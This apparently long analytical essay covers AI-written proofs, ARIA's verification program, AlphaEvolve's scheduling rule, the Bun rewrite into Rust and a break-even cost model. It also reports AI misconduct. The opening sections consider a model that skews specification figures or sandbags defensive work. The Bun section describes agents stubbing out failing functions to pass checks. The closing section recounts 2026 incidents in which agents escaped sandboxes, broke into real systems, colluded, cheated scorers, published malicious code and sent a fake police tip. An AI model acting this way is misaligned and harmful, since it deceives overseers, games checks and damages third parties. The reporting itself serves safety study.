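Ammann plans to build open-source tools that let many AI agents produce verified software at the same time. Existing proof tools were made for people, who work on text files and wait for the checker. In the new system, programs, specifications and proofs would be entries in a shared database. To record a theorem, an agent would have to submit a proof, and the database would reject the entry if the proof failed. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could try different routes to a proof without waiting for each other. The database would also keep failed attempts and a record of who tried what.

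People would spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, because everything else would have a machine-checked proof. Tools would help them by showing unusual cases, such as an outcome that a specification allows but its author probably did not want. Someone also has to confirm that a proof applies to the software in use, not a slightly different version. The Beneficial AI Foundation has this problem with its altered Rust code. To rely on a proof, a regulator or another company needs a way to confirm that it applies to the software in use without trusting whoever supplied the proof.

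Ammann lists as an open question whether leading models will stay "reasonably steerable" through 2030. The question may seem odd, since the plan relies on proofs that nobody has to trust. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for research proposals from the same month, says that people can get speed from AI without trusting it.

The two statements are compatible. If people have fixed the specification, a dishonest model can at worst fail to deliver a proof. But the models would also help write the specifications and world models. In the grid example, a dishonest model could suggest 0.04 for the largest disturbance, despite having seen evidence of 0.06, to get its controller approved. The verifier would accept the proof, so a person would have to notice the wrong figure, perhaps among thousands of correct ones from the same model. A model could also quietly do poor work on defensive software,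 and the team might conclude that the task was too hard. The less steerable the models become, the more of the specification people will have to write and check themselves, and the less labor the program will save.

### What ARIA has funded since May 2026

The call for proposals offered £20 million for security software with machine-checked proofs. ARIA argues that attackers have the advantage today only because of how people build software. An attacker needs to find one input that makes a program do something its designers did not intend. If the designers can specify everything the program may do and prove that it does nothing else, no such input exists.

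ARIA acknowledges that formal verification guarantees only the behavior that the specification and the proof cover. The guarantee also excludes attacks that trick people, exploit wrong settings or tamper with a supplier's product. ARIA estimates that attacks on the software alone account for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so even perfect proofs would leave most of that cost.

Teams are to work in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, a team of typically two to four people builds a component and proves it correct, using AI for as much of the work as possible. An independent team that has had full view of the work then attacks the component for a week. In the last week, the builders study the results and choose a harder target. This is the HACMS method with much shorter phases. Kathleen Fisher, who formerly led HACMS, is now ARIA's chief executive. The frequent attacks are useful because they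 test the specification and the assumptions, which the proof cannot test.

By October 2026, the overview page of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* listed eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code that runs on millions of Android devices. On the *Safeguarded AI* funding page in November, ARIA still promised to announce the successful teams in the coming months and invited more applications. On the tools side, ARIA lists 22 theory projects, mostly at universities.

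It is too early to judge the program by its results, because the first cycle was due to start on September 1 and even a team that began on time could not have finished it before late October. The projects on containing agents could be the most relevant to AI safety, because they would apply the HACMS arrangement to the AI itself. A small proven program would limit what a general agent can reach, as seL4 limited the camera program.

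### Comparing AI-written proofs with seL4

Opus 5.5 proved the VeriContest theorems for about $1.35 each, but we can't use that figure to estimate the cost of a proof like seL4's, which took person-years of work. The VeriContest theorems were about separate short programs with ready-made specifications. In seL4, the operations share the same memory, and each has to preserve more than 150 invariants that the team first had to discover.

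ARIA gives about 27 person-years for seL4's 9,300 lines of code, which include the assembly and start-up code that the 2009 proof left out. Totals of this size also include years spent building tools that an AI project today can reuse. The fairest comparison is the 11 person-years spent on the seL4 proof itself, though even that is a little too high, because the team expected to need only 6 the next time.

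ARIA's cycles suggest roughly how much improvement it hopes for. Three people working for six weeks is about a third of a person-year. Proving a kernel like seL4 correct in that time would take about a thirtieth of the human labor that seL4's proof took, or about a seventeenth of what the seL4 team expected to need for a second kernel. Computing would be an additional expense, for which ARIA allows up to £200,000 a cycle on average. ARIA has not promised to verify a kernel in six weeks, and the first targets may be much smaller.

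At present, it is more useful to compare where the faults are. Researchers tested CompCert on random programs as part of a study that found 325 bugs in various C compilers. According to Fisher and colleagues, the bugs in CompCert were in an unverified part and in its description of the hardware. In six years of processor time, the researchers found no case in which the verified part produced wrong code. Fuzzing the AI-written version of zlib gave much the same result.

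Both are real programs, and testers found faults in both only outside the proof. A proof seems to protect code equally well whether a person or an AI wrote it, as expected if the checker is sound. The comparison is limited because the crash in zlib's unproven archive reader was the kind of fault that random testing finds easily. An error in the specification is much harder to find that way, since the program behaves exactly as specified.

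For a fair comparison of effort, a team would have to report how many lines its proof covers, who wrote the specification, what the proof assumes, and how much human time and computing the work took, including failed attempts. It would also have to report how much work later changes to the software require. Proving the new reply permission in seL4 took a person-year, and software that defends against AI-assisted attackers will probably need frequent changes.

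## A readable program in Google's data centers, and where programs still lose

seL4 has to behave correctly in every case, so its team needed a proof. Many other programs only have to make good choices, and measurement can show whether they do. AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for programs of this kind. Language models propose changes to a program's code, and an automatic score selects among them.

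### The search loop

In *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025), an engineer provides a working program, which can be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The engineer also writes an evaluation function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores, where higher is better.

AlphaEvolve then draws an earlier program from a database, along with a few others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model returns an edit, which consists of a passage to find and its replacement. Ordinary software applies the edit, runs the evaluation function on the new program and stores it with its score so that later rounds can build on it. The database keeps some variety as well as the best programs, so the search is less likely to get stuck on one idea. New programs go through small, easy tests first, which weed out faulty ones using little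 computation.

AlphaEvolve used this loop to find a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The standard recursive method, based on work from 1969, needs 49.

The loop suits an untrusted builder in one respect, because a bad suggestion gets a bad score regardless of the model's description of it. But an edit could score well and also do harm that the score doesn't measure, so somebody still has to read the winning program.

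### The scheduling rule

Google's cluster manager, Borg, assigns computing jobs to machines. Each job needs processor capacity (CPU) and memory. If a machine runs out of one, no further job fits, and whatever remains of the other is stranded. Borg first finds the machines with room for a job, then ranks them with a scoring rule. AlphaEvolve started from Google's existing rule and searched for a better one.

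The rule it found takes four numbers. Let *c* be the CPU the job requires divided by the CPU the machine has free, and let *m* be the same fraction for memory. Then

score = −(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*),

and Borg picks the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives.

Suppose a job needs 4 processors and 16 gigabytes of memory. One machine has 8 processors and 32 gigabytes free, so *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. Another has 5 processors and 160 gigabytes free, so *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.1 and the score is about −9. The rule picks the first machine. On the second, the job would leave only one processor free to use the remaining 144 gigabytes of memory. The difference in scores comes from the last two terms. Their sum is smallest when *c* and *m* are equal, so the rule gives higher scores to machines whose free capacity is in the same proportions as the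 job's needs. The first two terms raise the scores of machines with more free capacity.

Anyone can calculate this by hand. A careful reader will also notice that the rule would divide by zero for a job requiring no memory, so other code has to rule such jobs out. A reader can't tell from the formula why its four terms should count equally, or why it does better than similar formulas. It is a rule of thumb of the kind Skalse was willing to accept, and the case for it is based on measurement.

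During the search, a simulator scored each candidate on historical records of Google's workloads and capacity. Novikov and colleagues then tested the winner on recent records that the search had not used. It beat the old rule, and Google deployed it in all its data centers. Measurements after deployment agreed with the simulator. On average, the new rule recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources.

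The team had considered deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to choose machines by trial and error. They report that the code performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy, qualities they consider essential in a system this important. They give no figures for the network, so outsiders can't judge how much better the code performed. Still, a company with strong incentives to use neural networks chose a few lines of arithmetic for ordinary engineering reasons.

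Borg's design also made the choice safer because the rule only ranks machines that Borg has already found suitable. A bad rule could waste capacity, but it could not put a job on a machine without room for it.

### Where the score comes from

The scheduling problem was unusually well suited to AlphaEvolve. The simulator could test a candidate program without touching a real machine, stranded capacity is easy to count, and Google schedules so much work that a gain of less than 1% is worth having. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automatic evaluator, so it can't be used for tasks where people have to run experiments by hand.

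Even where a score is possible, someone has to design it correctly. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve, describes experts who had spent many months uncovering hidden constraints and working out which scoring would lead to valid solutions. This is the specification problem again, in a form that allows trial and error.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) lists later uses, some of which produced explicit rules like the scheduler's. A better rule for reorganizing stored data in Spanner, Google's database, cut excess writing to storage by 20%, and the company FM Logistic improved its delivery routes by 10.4%. In other cases, AlphaEvolve improved a neural network instead of replacing it. Changes to a network that corrects DNA sequencing data led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants, and an improved network for planning power flows on a grid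 found workable solutions over 88% of the time, up from 14%. These networks are still unreadable, though the code around them may be readable. The list is promotional and gives few details of the tests. It also can't show that code would have failed in the second group, because the customers already had networks and wanted better ones.

Some of the readable rules speed up opaque AI too. One rule from the 2025 paper decides how to split up large matrix multiplications, and it shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%.

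### Programs against models in games

Google reports no comparison between its scheduling rule and a general agent, which would probably be too slow and expensive to consult about every job. Games allow a direct comparison. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and cheap model, write Python programs for 16 one-player text games, including Sudoku and Minesweeper. The programs then played without calling a model. During development, a draft scored 0 if it made an illegal move and otherwise between 0.5 and 1, depending on how well it played. Each game took an average of about 89 rounds of revision.

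The finished programs averaged 0.870 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.2 at high reasoning effort averaged 0.844 playing directly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.707. Gemini 2.5 Flash itself managed only 0.673, so the small model did much better by writing a player than by being one. The programs and GPT-5.2 tied on eight games and differed on these:

| Game | Written program | GPT-5.2, high effort |
|---|---|---|
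| Peg Jump | 1.000 | 0.429 |
| Fifteen Puzzle | 0.597 | 0.183 |
| 2048 | 0.912 | 0.745 |
| Sokoban | 0.850 | 0.867 |
| Secretary | 0.750 | 0.800 |
| Minesweeper | 0.940 | 1.000 |
| Blackjack | 0.410 | 0.480 |
| Bandit | 0.459 | 1.000 |

GPT-5.2 would have had the higher average without Peg Jump, and it played each game only five times, so the fairest reading is a draw. The programs lost by the most in Bandit, where the player has to find the best of several options with unknown payoffs. Textbooks contain short programs that do this well, so a better builder could probably have closed that gap.

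GPT-5.2 played 240 matches, some at high effort and some with no reasoning, for about $640, or about $2.70 a match. Running the programs cost almost nothing, not counting the cost of writing them.

An auditor can read how the Minesweeper program plays. It opens a square near the middle and then looks for squares that must be safe. If one clue requires exactly one mine among squares A and B, and another requires exactly one among A, B and C, then C is safe. When it can deduce nothing more, it guesses the square with the lowest estimated risk. One line assumes that the board has ten mines, which a comment describes as common. Nobody can look up what GPT-5.2 assumes, but an auditor would find this line in minutes and could ask what happens on other boards.

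The choice of games favored programs, though. Lou and colleagues left out nine games that consist of free text or conversation, such as Mafia, in which players try to talk each other into mistakes. They tested complete programs only on one-player games, because good play against an opponent often requires searching through possible replies. In two-player games, their code only rejected illegal moves, and the model chose among the legal ones. That alone was enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash to win 56% of its matches against the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which won 38%.

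A model can also write a game's rules as code and leave the choice of moves to a standard search program. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports that this approach beat having a model choose moves directly at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four. But the usual test of such code, which compares its predictions with games played at random, was a poor guide to how well it played. Code with an error that matters only in rare positions can pass this test because random games seldom reach them, but a strong opponent may steer the game toward them. A simulator based on past workloads could have similar gaps, which is why Google's measurements after deployment are stronger evidence than its simulations.

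Programs have an obvious advantage when decisions must be fast. In *Code to Control* (2026), a model wrote controllers for six Atari games using 120 requests and 487,000 tokens (pieces of text) in total. The controllers chose each action without calling a language model, and did so faster than a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The programs in *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) respond to new screenshots five times a second, while the model revises the code between runs. Their speed depends partly on calls to visual services, so the readable code may not process all of the images itself.

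### Chess engines became less readable

Chess has fixed rules, a clear result and a board that fits in a line of text, and for decades it suited written programs. The chess engine Stockfish has two main parts, a search and an evaluation. The search tries out moves and replies, skipping sequences that can't change its choice, and the evaluation scores each position the search reaches. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, this score originally came from a formula that experts built by hand from chess concepts. In August 2020, the developers added a small neural network that could supply the score instead.

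Stockfish typically examines only about half as many positions per second with the network as with the handwritten formula, but plays much better, according to documentation quoted on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish 12, the first release with the network, won at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against version 11. Version 16.1 removed the formula entirely. Segerie and Gédéon cited Stockfish as a program that grew stronger without growing longer, but since version 12 much of its strength has come from a network whose weights aren't counted as lines of code.

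People still write Stockfish's search and shape what its network receives. Version 18 added inputs indicating which pieces are under threat, and version 19 added features for pairs of pawns. This design is close to the mixed program that Skalse's critic proposed, and the worst a bad evaluation can do is lose a game.

General agents are far behind such engines. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) presents a language model trained for chess that rated more than 600 points above one general frontier model and more than 450 above another, enough to win about 95% of games or more. The chess-trained model was still weaker than Leela, an engine built around a neural network. The paper attributes the gap with Leela to the difficulty of putting expert knowledge into words. Tegmark's plan to export what networks have learned faces the same difficulty.

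At chess, narrow software easily beats general agents, but the best narrow software isn't fully readable. Stockfish 11, the readable version, already played better than any human. It lost its place to another narrow engine in a contest where every small gain in strength counts. Small gains matter in much the same way to a trading firm, but a delivery company might well accept slightly longer routes in return for a program its staff can understand and repair.

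### Which tasks favor a program

Image recognition shares two of the features that made scheduling easy. It has a clear score, because people can label the pictures, and the volume of work is enormous. Yet Segerie and Gédéon's flower recognizer performed clearly worse than an ordinary network. A color picture of only 200 by 200 pixels contains 120,000 numbers, none of which means much alone, whereas each of the scheduler's four numbers has a name. A good score helps a builder find a program that works, but the program's readability depends more on whether a few meaningful quantities carry most of the information.

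Open-ended conversation has neither advantage. The input can be any sentence, and nobody can calculate how good a letter of condolence is. A language model could grade the letters, but then the program would be only as good as an opaque model's grading. People will probably keep using general agents for this work for a long time.

A delivered program is therefore most likely to succeed when an automatic score captures what the customer wants, a few named quantities describe each case, and future cases resemble the ones in the tests. The last condition is hard to meet when people are trying to defeat the program, because they look for cases the tests missed. High volume helps pay for the search for a program, but it doesn't make one possible.

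Many jobs combine both kinds of task. In an insurance office, a person or a language model could turn customers' letters into forms, and a readable program could then calculate the payments. As with Skalse's medical adviser, the accuracy of the results would depend on the accuracy of the forms.

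## What a purpose-built program costs: the Bun rewrite and a break-even calculation

How much work a program must do to pay for itself depends on what its owner spends on writing, checking and updating it. Writing has become much cheaper. A large and well-documented example is the rewrite of Bun, a toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Bun gets over 22 million downloads a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, now works for Anthropic. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of the model Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days.

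The Bun translation is good evidence of what AI programming labor costs. Bun itself is far from narrow, since it runs whatever program a developer gives it.

### Translating half a million lines

Bun had a long history of crashes and memory leaks. In Zig, programmers have to make sure the program releases each piece of memory exactly once, and they sometimes forget or do it twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so the move to Rust gave Bun an automatic check on every later edit, though only for one class of error. The compiler relaxes some of its checks inside blocks marked "unsafe", which hold about 27,000 of the new version's 780,000 lines. An auditor can at least find those blocks by searching for the word.

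The Zig code was 535,496 lines long, not counting comments. Sumner first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to turning Zig patterns into Rust. After a trial on three of the 1,448 files, he started the main run. One agent wrote the Rust version of a file, two looked for faults in it, and a fourth made corrections. The reviewing agents saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. Sumner used about 50 automated workflows. At the peak, four ran at once with 16 agents each, and together they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

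None of this code worked at first. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. When told to get everything to compile, some agents replaced the failing functions with empty stand-ins, and others wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He spent most of the 11 days watching the output and correcting the process that produced the code instead of the code itself.

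Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. The Linux suite had 60,624 tests, which made about 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on every platform, and he reports that nobody skipped or deleted any. Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust* mentions critics who said that some tests had been changed so that the Rust version would pass, which a count of deleted tests wouldn't show.

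The AI usage up to the merge would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of the original code. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, and that the team would never have spent that year on the rewrite.

### The bill after the merge

Sumner's July account lists 19 known regressions (faults that the old version didn't have), all of which the team had fixed by then. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line added a file to a list and checked the result. Zig adds the file in every build. The Rust version used a kind of check that the compiler removes from release builds, and this also removed the step that added the file. The developers' debug builds worked, but a feature broke for some users. Someone comparing the two versions could easily miss this,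 because the lines match.

Another regression occurred because an agent had written 64 as a placeholder where the original had a larger number. This cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and real projects hit the limit.

Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, disputes that the tests justified the merge. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be enough to catch those in a million lines of unreviewed Rust. Sumner did read a lot of the code himself, and the agents could compare it with the original as well as run the tests. But Kelley is right that tests only cover behavior that somebody thought to test. Nineteen regressions, roughly one per 28,000 lines of the original, is few for a program of this size, but that count includes only the ones people had found.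 Neither man is neutral, since Sumner's employer sells the model and Kelley had fallen out with Bun's team.

The $165,000 also excludes the testing infrastructure, the Anthropic staff who worked on the code, and the AI usage after the merge, as Lockwood (2026) points out in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* If all this cost $10,000 a day, he says, the total would have been approaching $800,000 by late July. The $10,000 is a supposition, and some of the later work went into new features. Still, three engineers at $250,000 each cost $750,000 a year, so on Lockwood's supposition the translation would have saved a great deal of time but no money.

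Lockwood also counted the pull requests from Bun's own coding bot that nobody had yet accepted or rejected. There were 1,277 on July 9 and 2,475 on July 27, a net increase of about 67 a day. By mid-August, according to Piirainen's *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, the project had over 5,000 open pull requests and had missed several announced release dates. Many of these pull requests may be trivial or duplicates, but a person or another AI has to decide on each one.

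The first stable release came out on August 20, 14 weeks after the merge. The translation doesn't explain all of the wait, because the release also added many new features and, according to *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), fixed over 2,900 issues. Two weeks later, *Bun v1.4.1* (jarred, 2026) reported fixes for another 202 issues but didn't count how many came from the translation. The next version repaired two regressions that version 1.4.1 had introduced.

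There is independent evidence that the new version works. Willison (2026) looked inside his copy of Claude Code in July and found it already running the Rust version. The company Prisma, which had struggled with a memory leak in Bun, ran the same test on both versions. The old one used more and more memory until the system shut it down, while the new one's memory use leveled off at about 118 megabytes.

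### Rebuilding a program without its source code

Sumner's agents could read the code they were translating. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark Epoch AI developed with the evaluation group METR, a model can run an existing program but can't see its source code or use the internet. It must write a new program that gives exactly the same output, and some of the tests are hidden from it.

One of the 25 programs is gotree, a toolkit for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing only an unusual case in a rarely used command. The model may have seen gotree's public code during training. But memorization probably wasn't the main reason for the models' success, because Epoch AI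 found that they rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others they apparently had memorized.

Larger programs cost more. A single run on one of the largest took 19 days and cost $2,600. Models still can't complete every task in the benchmark.

### An original to copy

In both cases, a program that did the job already existed and served as the specification. An agent unsure what gotree should print for a damaged file could run gotree and look. Bun also had years of tests written by its developers. Gergely, in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, thinks others could do the same, but they would need a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, extremely robust tests, and a willingness to spend a lot on AI without knowing how well it will work.

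A company that wants a new program to check insurance claims has no original program to compare it with. It may have records of how its staff or a general agent decided past claims, and a builder model could test its drafts against those. But the records will include mistakes and won't cover new kinds of claims. Somebody has to find the mistakes and decide how the program should handle new kinds of claims, and neither Sumner's $165,000 nor Epoch AI's $251 includes the cost of that work.

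### What happens when code is cheap

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started and kept growing with use. The company reached its target in the tenth month.

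Conditions were unusually good, including no company limit on AI usage, and He and colleagues treat the gain as an upper limit on what to expect elsewhere. The gain was largest in newer parts of the code and barely present in old ones. Its exact size is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools.

Reviewing did not speed up in the same way. Each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. Automated reviewers soon covered more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes that engineers later undid stayed flat, which suggests that reviewing less did little harm. That may be good enough for ordinary business software. It is much less reassuring if the builder model might hide a flaw on purpose, because engineers undo a change only after they notice something wrong with it.

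Open-source projects show some of the same pressure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organizations, mostly AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such signs. That gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. For contributors classed as operating fleets of agents, the rate fell below 30%, though it was already only about 50% before such agents were in use. AI-written code may also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

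The amount of finished software has grown less than the amount of code. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers. Developers made 40% more code changes with autocomplete tools. Interactive agents brought the cumulative gain to 140%, and autonomous agents brought it to 180%. But the number of projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. App stores had moderately more new apps, but total app use didn't increase.

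Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still do. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, and 0 would mean not at all. In the standard formula for a constant elasticity, giving both kinds of work equal weight for illustration,

output = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *A* is the amount of AI work, *H* is the amount of human work, and both start at 1. Doubling *A* raises output by 21%. Raising *A* without limit raises it by only 26% in total, because the human work holds everything else back.

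The human work on a delivered program is mostly deciding what it should do and checking that it does it. At 200 lines an hour, reading a program as long as gotree (16,000 lines) once would take 80 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, that would cost $8,000, about 32 times the cost of having Opus 4.7 write its version. At the same rates, reading Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust would take 3,900 hours and cost $390,000.

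### The break-even volume

The choice between a program and a general agent depends on how often the task comes up. If it comes up *N* times a year and the agent costs *g* per task, the agent costs *gN* a year.

The program has a fixed yearly cost, *F*, for building, auditing and upkeep. It completes most tasks itself at a cost of *p* each. A share *r* of the tasks, the fallback rate, goes to a person or a general agent at a cost of *h* each. The average task therefore costs (1 − *r*)*p* + *rh*, and the year costs

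*F* + *N*[(1 − *r*)*p* + *rh*].

Setting the two yearly costs equal gives the break-even volume:

*N* = *F* / (*g* − [(1 − *r*)*p* + *rh*]).

The program is cheaper above this volume. If the bracket is at least *g*, the program doesn't pay for itself at any volume.

These figures are hypothetical. An insurance office pays $20,000 for a builder model to write a claims program and $80,000 for people to specify and audit it. The program lasts four years and upkeep costs $15,000 a year, so *F* is $100,000 / 4 + $15,000 = $40,000 a year. An agent would cost $0.50 a claim, and the program costs $0.001. The program passes 5% of claims to a clerk, who costs $4 for each of those claims.

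The average claim then costs 0.95 × $0.001 + 0.05 × $4, or about $0.201, nearly all of which pays for the clerk. The program saves $0.299 a claim compared with the agent, so *N* is $40,000 / $0.299, or about 134,000 claims a year. That is roughly 370 a day, which is more than a small office handles but well within a large insurer's volume.

Each row of this table changes one assumption and keeps the rest.

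| Assumption changed | Break-even volume, tasks a year |
|---|---|
| None | 134,000 |
| Building is free | 117,000 |
| Audit costs $20,000 instead of $80,000 | 84,000 |
| Upkeep costs $30,000 a year instead of $15,000 | 184,000 |
| Program lasts one year instead of four | 385,000 |
| Fallback rate is 10% instead of 5% | 404,000 |
| Agent costs $0.25 instead of $0.50 | 815,000 |

If programming were free, the break-even volume would fall by only an eighth, because building the program accounts for $5,000 of the $40,000 annual cost. A cheaper audit would lower it more. Writing proofs by hand used to make audits far more expensive, and seL4's proof took person-years. AI-written proofs could therefore improve the economics of such programs more than AI-written code could, as long as somebody can write the specification at a reasonable cost.

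The fallback rate and the agent's price change the break-even volume most, because both reduce the saving on every task. At a fallback rate of about 12.5% or more, the clerk's wages alone use up the saving, and the program can't break even at any volume. Whether the program is worth having can therefore depend on the last few percent of coverage, which consists of the odd cases that are hardest to write rules for.

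The owner can avoid the clerk's wages by sending the difficult claims to a general agent. If the agent handles them at its usual $0.50 each, the break-even volume drops to about 84,000 claims. An office with 134,000 claims a year would save about $23,000 annually this way, but it would then need safeguards for the agent as well as an audit of the program.

### What the formula leaves out

The calculation assumes that the program and the agent do the job equally well. If the agent makes one more serious error per 1,000 claims than the program, and each error costs $200 to fix, the agent's real cost rises to $0.70 a claim and the break-even volume drops to about 80,000. If the program makes more errors than the agent, the break-even volume rises instead.

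Agents also have fixed costs. Someone has to write their instructions, monitor them, and retest them when the AI company replaces the model. If this costs $10,000 a year, the program's fixed cost is only $30,000 higher than the agents', and the program breaks even at about 100,000 claims.

Several customers can combine their volume. Ten insurers with 20,000 claims each could share a program that none of them could justify alone, because copying software costs almost nothing and one audit can serve all of them. This works best when they want exactly the same program, since each special version needs its own checks, which add to the fixed cost.

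### Where the price of agent work is heading

This comparison should use the price per completed task. If an agent costs *c* per attempt and succeeds with probability *s*, and checking whether it succeeded is free, it needs 1/*s* attempts on average, so a completed task costs *c*/*s*. A model that costs $0.25 per attempt and succeeds half the time therefore costs $0.50 per completed task, the same as one that costs $0.45 and succeeds nine times in ten. If recognizing a failure takes a person's time, the first model is worse because it fails more often.

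The evidence on prices from 2025 and 2026 is mixed. The price of a fixed task is probably falling, because smaller models increasingly can do what only larger ones could do before. The Claude Haiku models showed this with proofs in Serbanuta and colleagues' test. Gergely suggests saving money by using an expensive model to plan and cheaper ones to write and review the code.

But people are also spending far more on single jobs. Epoch AI notes that many coding benchmarks limit spending to around $1–10, whereas gotree cost $251 and a larger program cost $2,600. For hard problems, people often pay for the best model available, as Sumner did. Agents now attempt bigger tasks, so this higher spending doesn't contradict a falling price for a fixed task.

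For checking insurance claims, the relevant price is that of a fixed task, and a fall in that price would weaken the case for the program. In the example, the program stops saving money once the agent's price drops from $0.50 to about $0.20. Suppose the price falls by 40% a year, which is another invented figure. It would be $0.30 in the second year and $0.18 in the third, so the program would save money for only two of its four years. To recover the $100,000 for building and auditing, plus two years of upkeep, in those two years, it would need about 327,000 claims a year instead of 134,000. An owner might reasonably decide to keep the agent and wait.

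The price might not fall that fast, because an insurer may prefer to spend the savings on a better model that makes fewer mistakes. The $0.50 figure may also be too low for tasks that need a lot of reasoning. GPT-5.2 cost Lou and colleagues $2.70 a game. If each task cost that much and everything else stayed the same, the program would break even at about 16,000 tasks a year.

Cheaper AI lowers the cost of both building programs and using agents. In the example, halving both costs raises the break-even volume from 134,000 to about 765,000, because the auditors and the clerk still cost the same. If audit, upkeep and fallback costs also halved, the break-even volume would barely change. On cost alone, then, AI labor helps programs compete with agents only if it cuts the cost of checking and of covering the odd cases at least as fast as it cuts the cost of agents.

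## The 2026 agent incidents and the risk that remains in the builder

The break-even calculation leaves out any harm the builder model does while writing the program. In the summer of 2026, two AI companies and a government institute reported that AI agents had attacked real computer systems during testing.

### The incidents

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got out through weaknesses in an internal service that supplied software packages. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, and obtained some private data and passwords. Agents that should have worked separately also left each other messages and divided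 up the work.

The agents were looking for answers to their test problems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on their six-day investigation at OpenAI for METR, the evaluation group. In Greenblatt's summary, within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every problem, and they then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it. OpenAI adds that the effort was pointless because most of the agents already had the answer and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found it.

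OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left them connected. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour.

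In July, Anthropic considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, in which a model does not act as its developers intend. In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew that judgment. Mythos 5 had kept saying that it was in a simulation. But when researchers replayed the run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

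The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

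In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added cases that the company considers much less severe. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* gives details of some of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was doing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about a homicide. The police system marked the tip as spam. While an Anthropic researcher was using Mythos 5 for internal work, the model queried a state agency's database without paying the fee.

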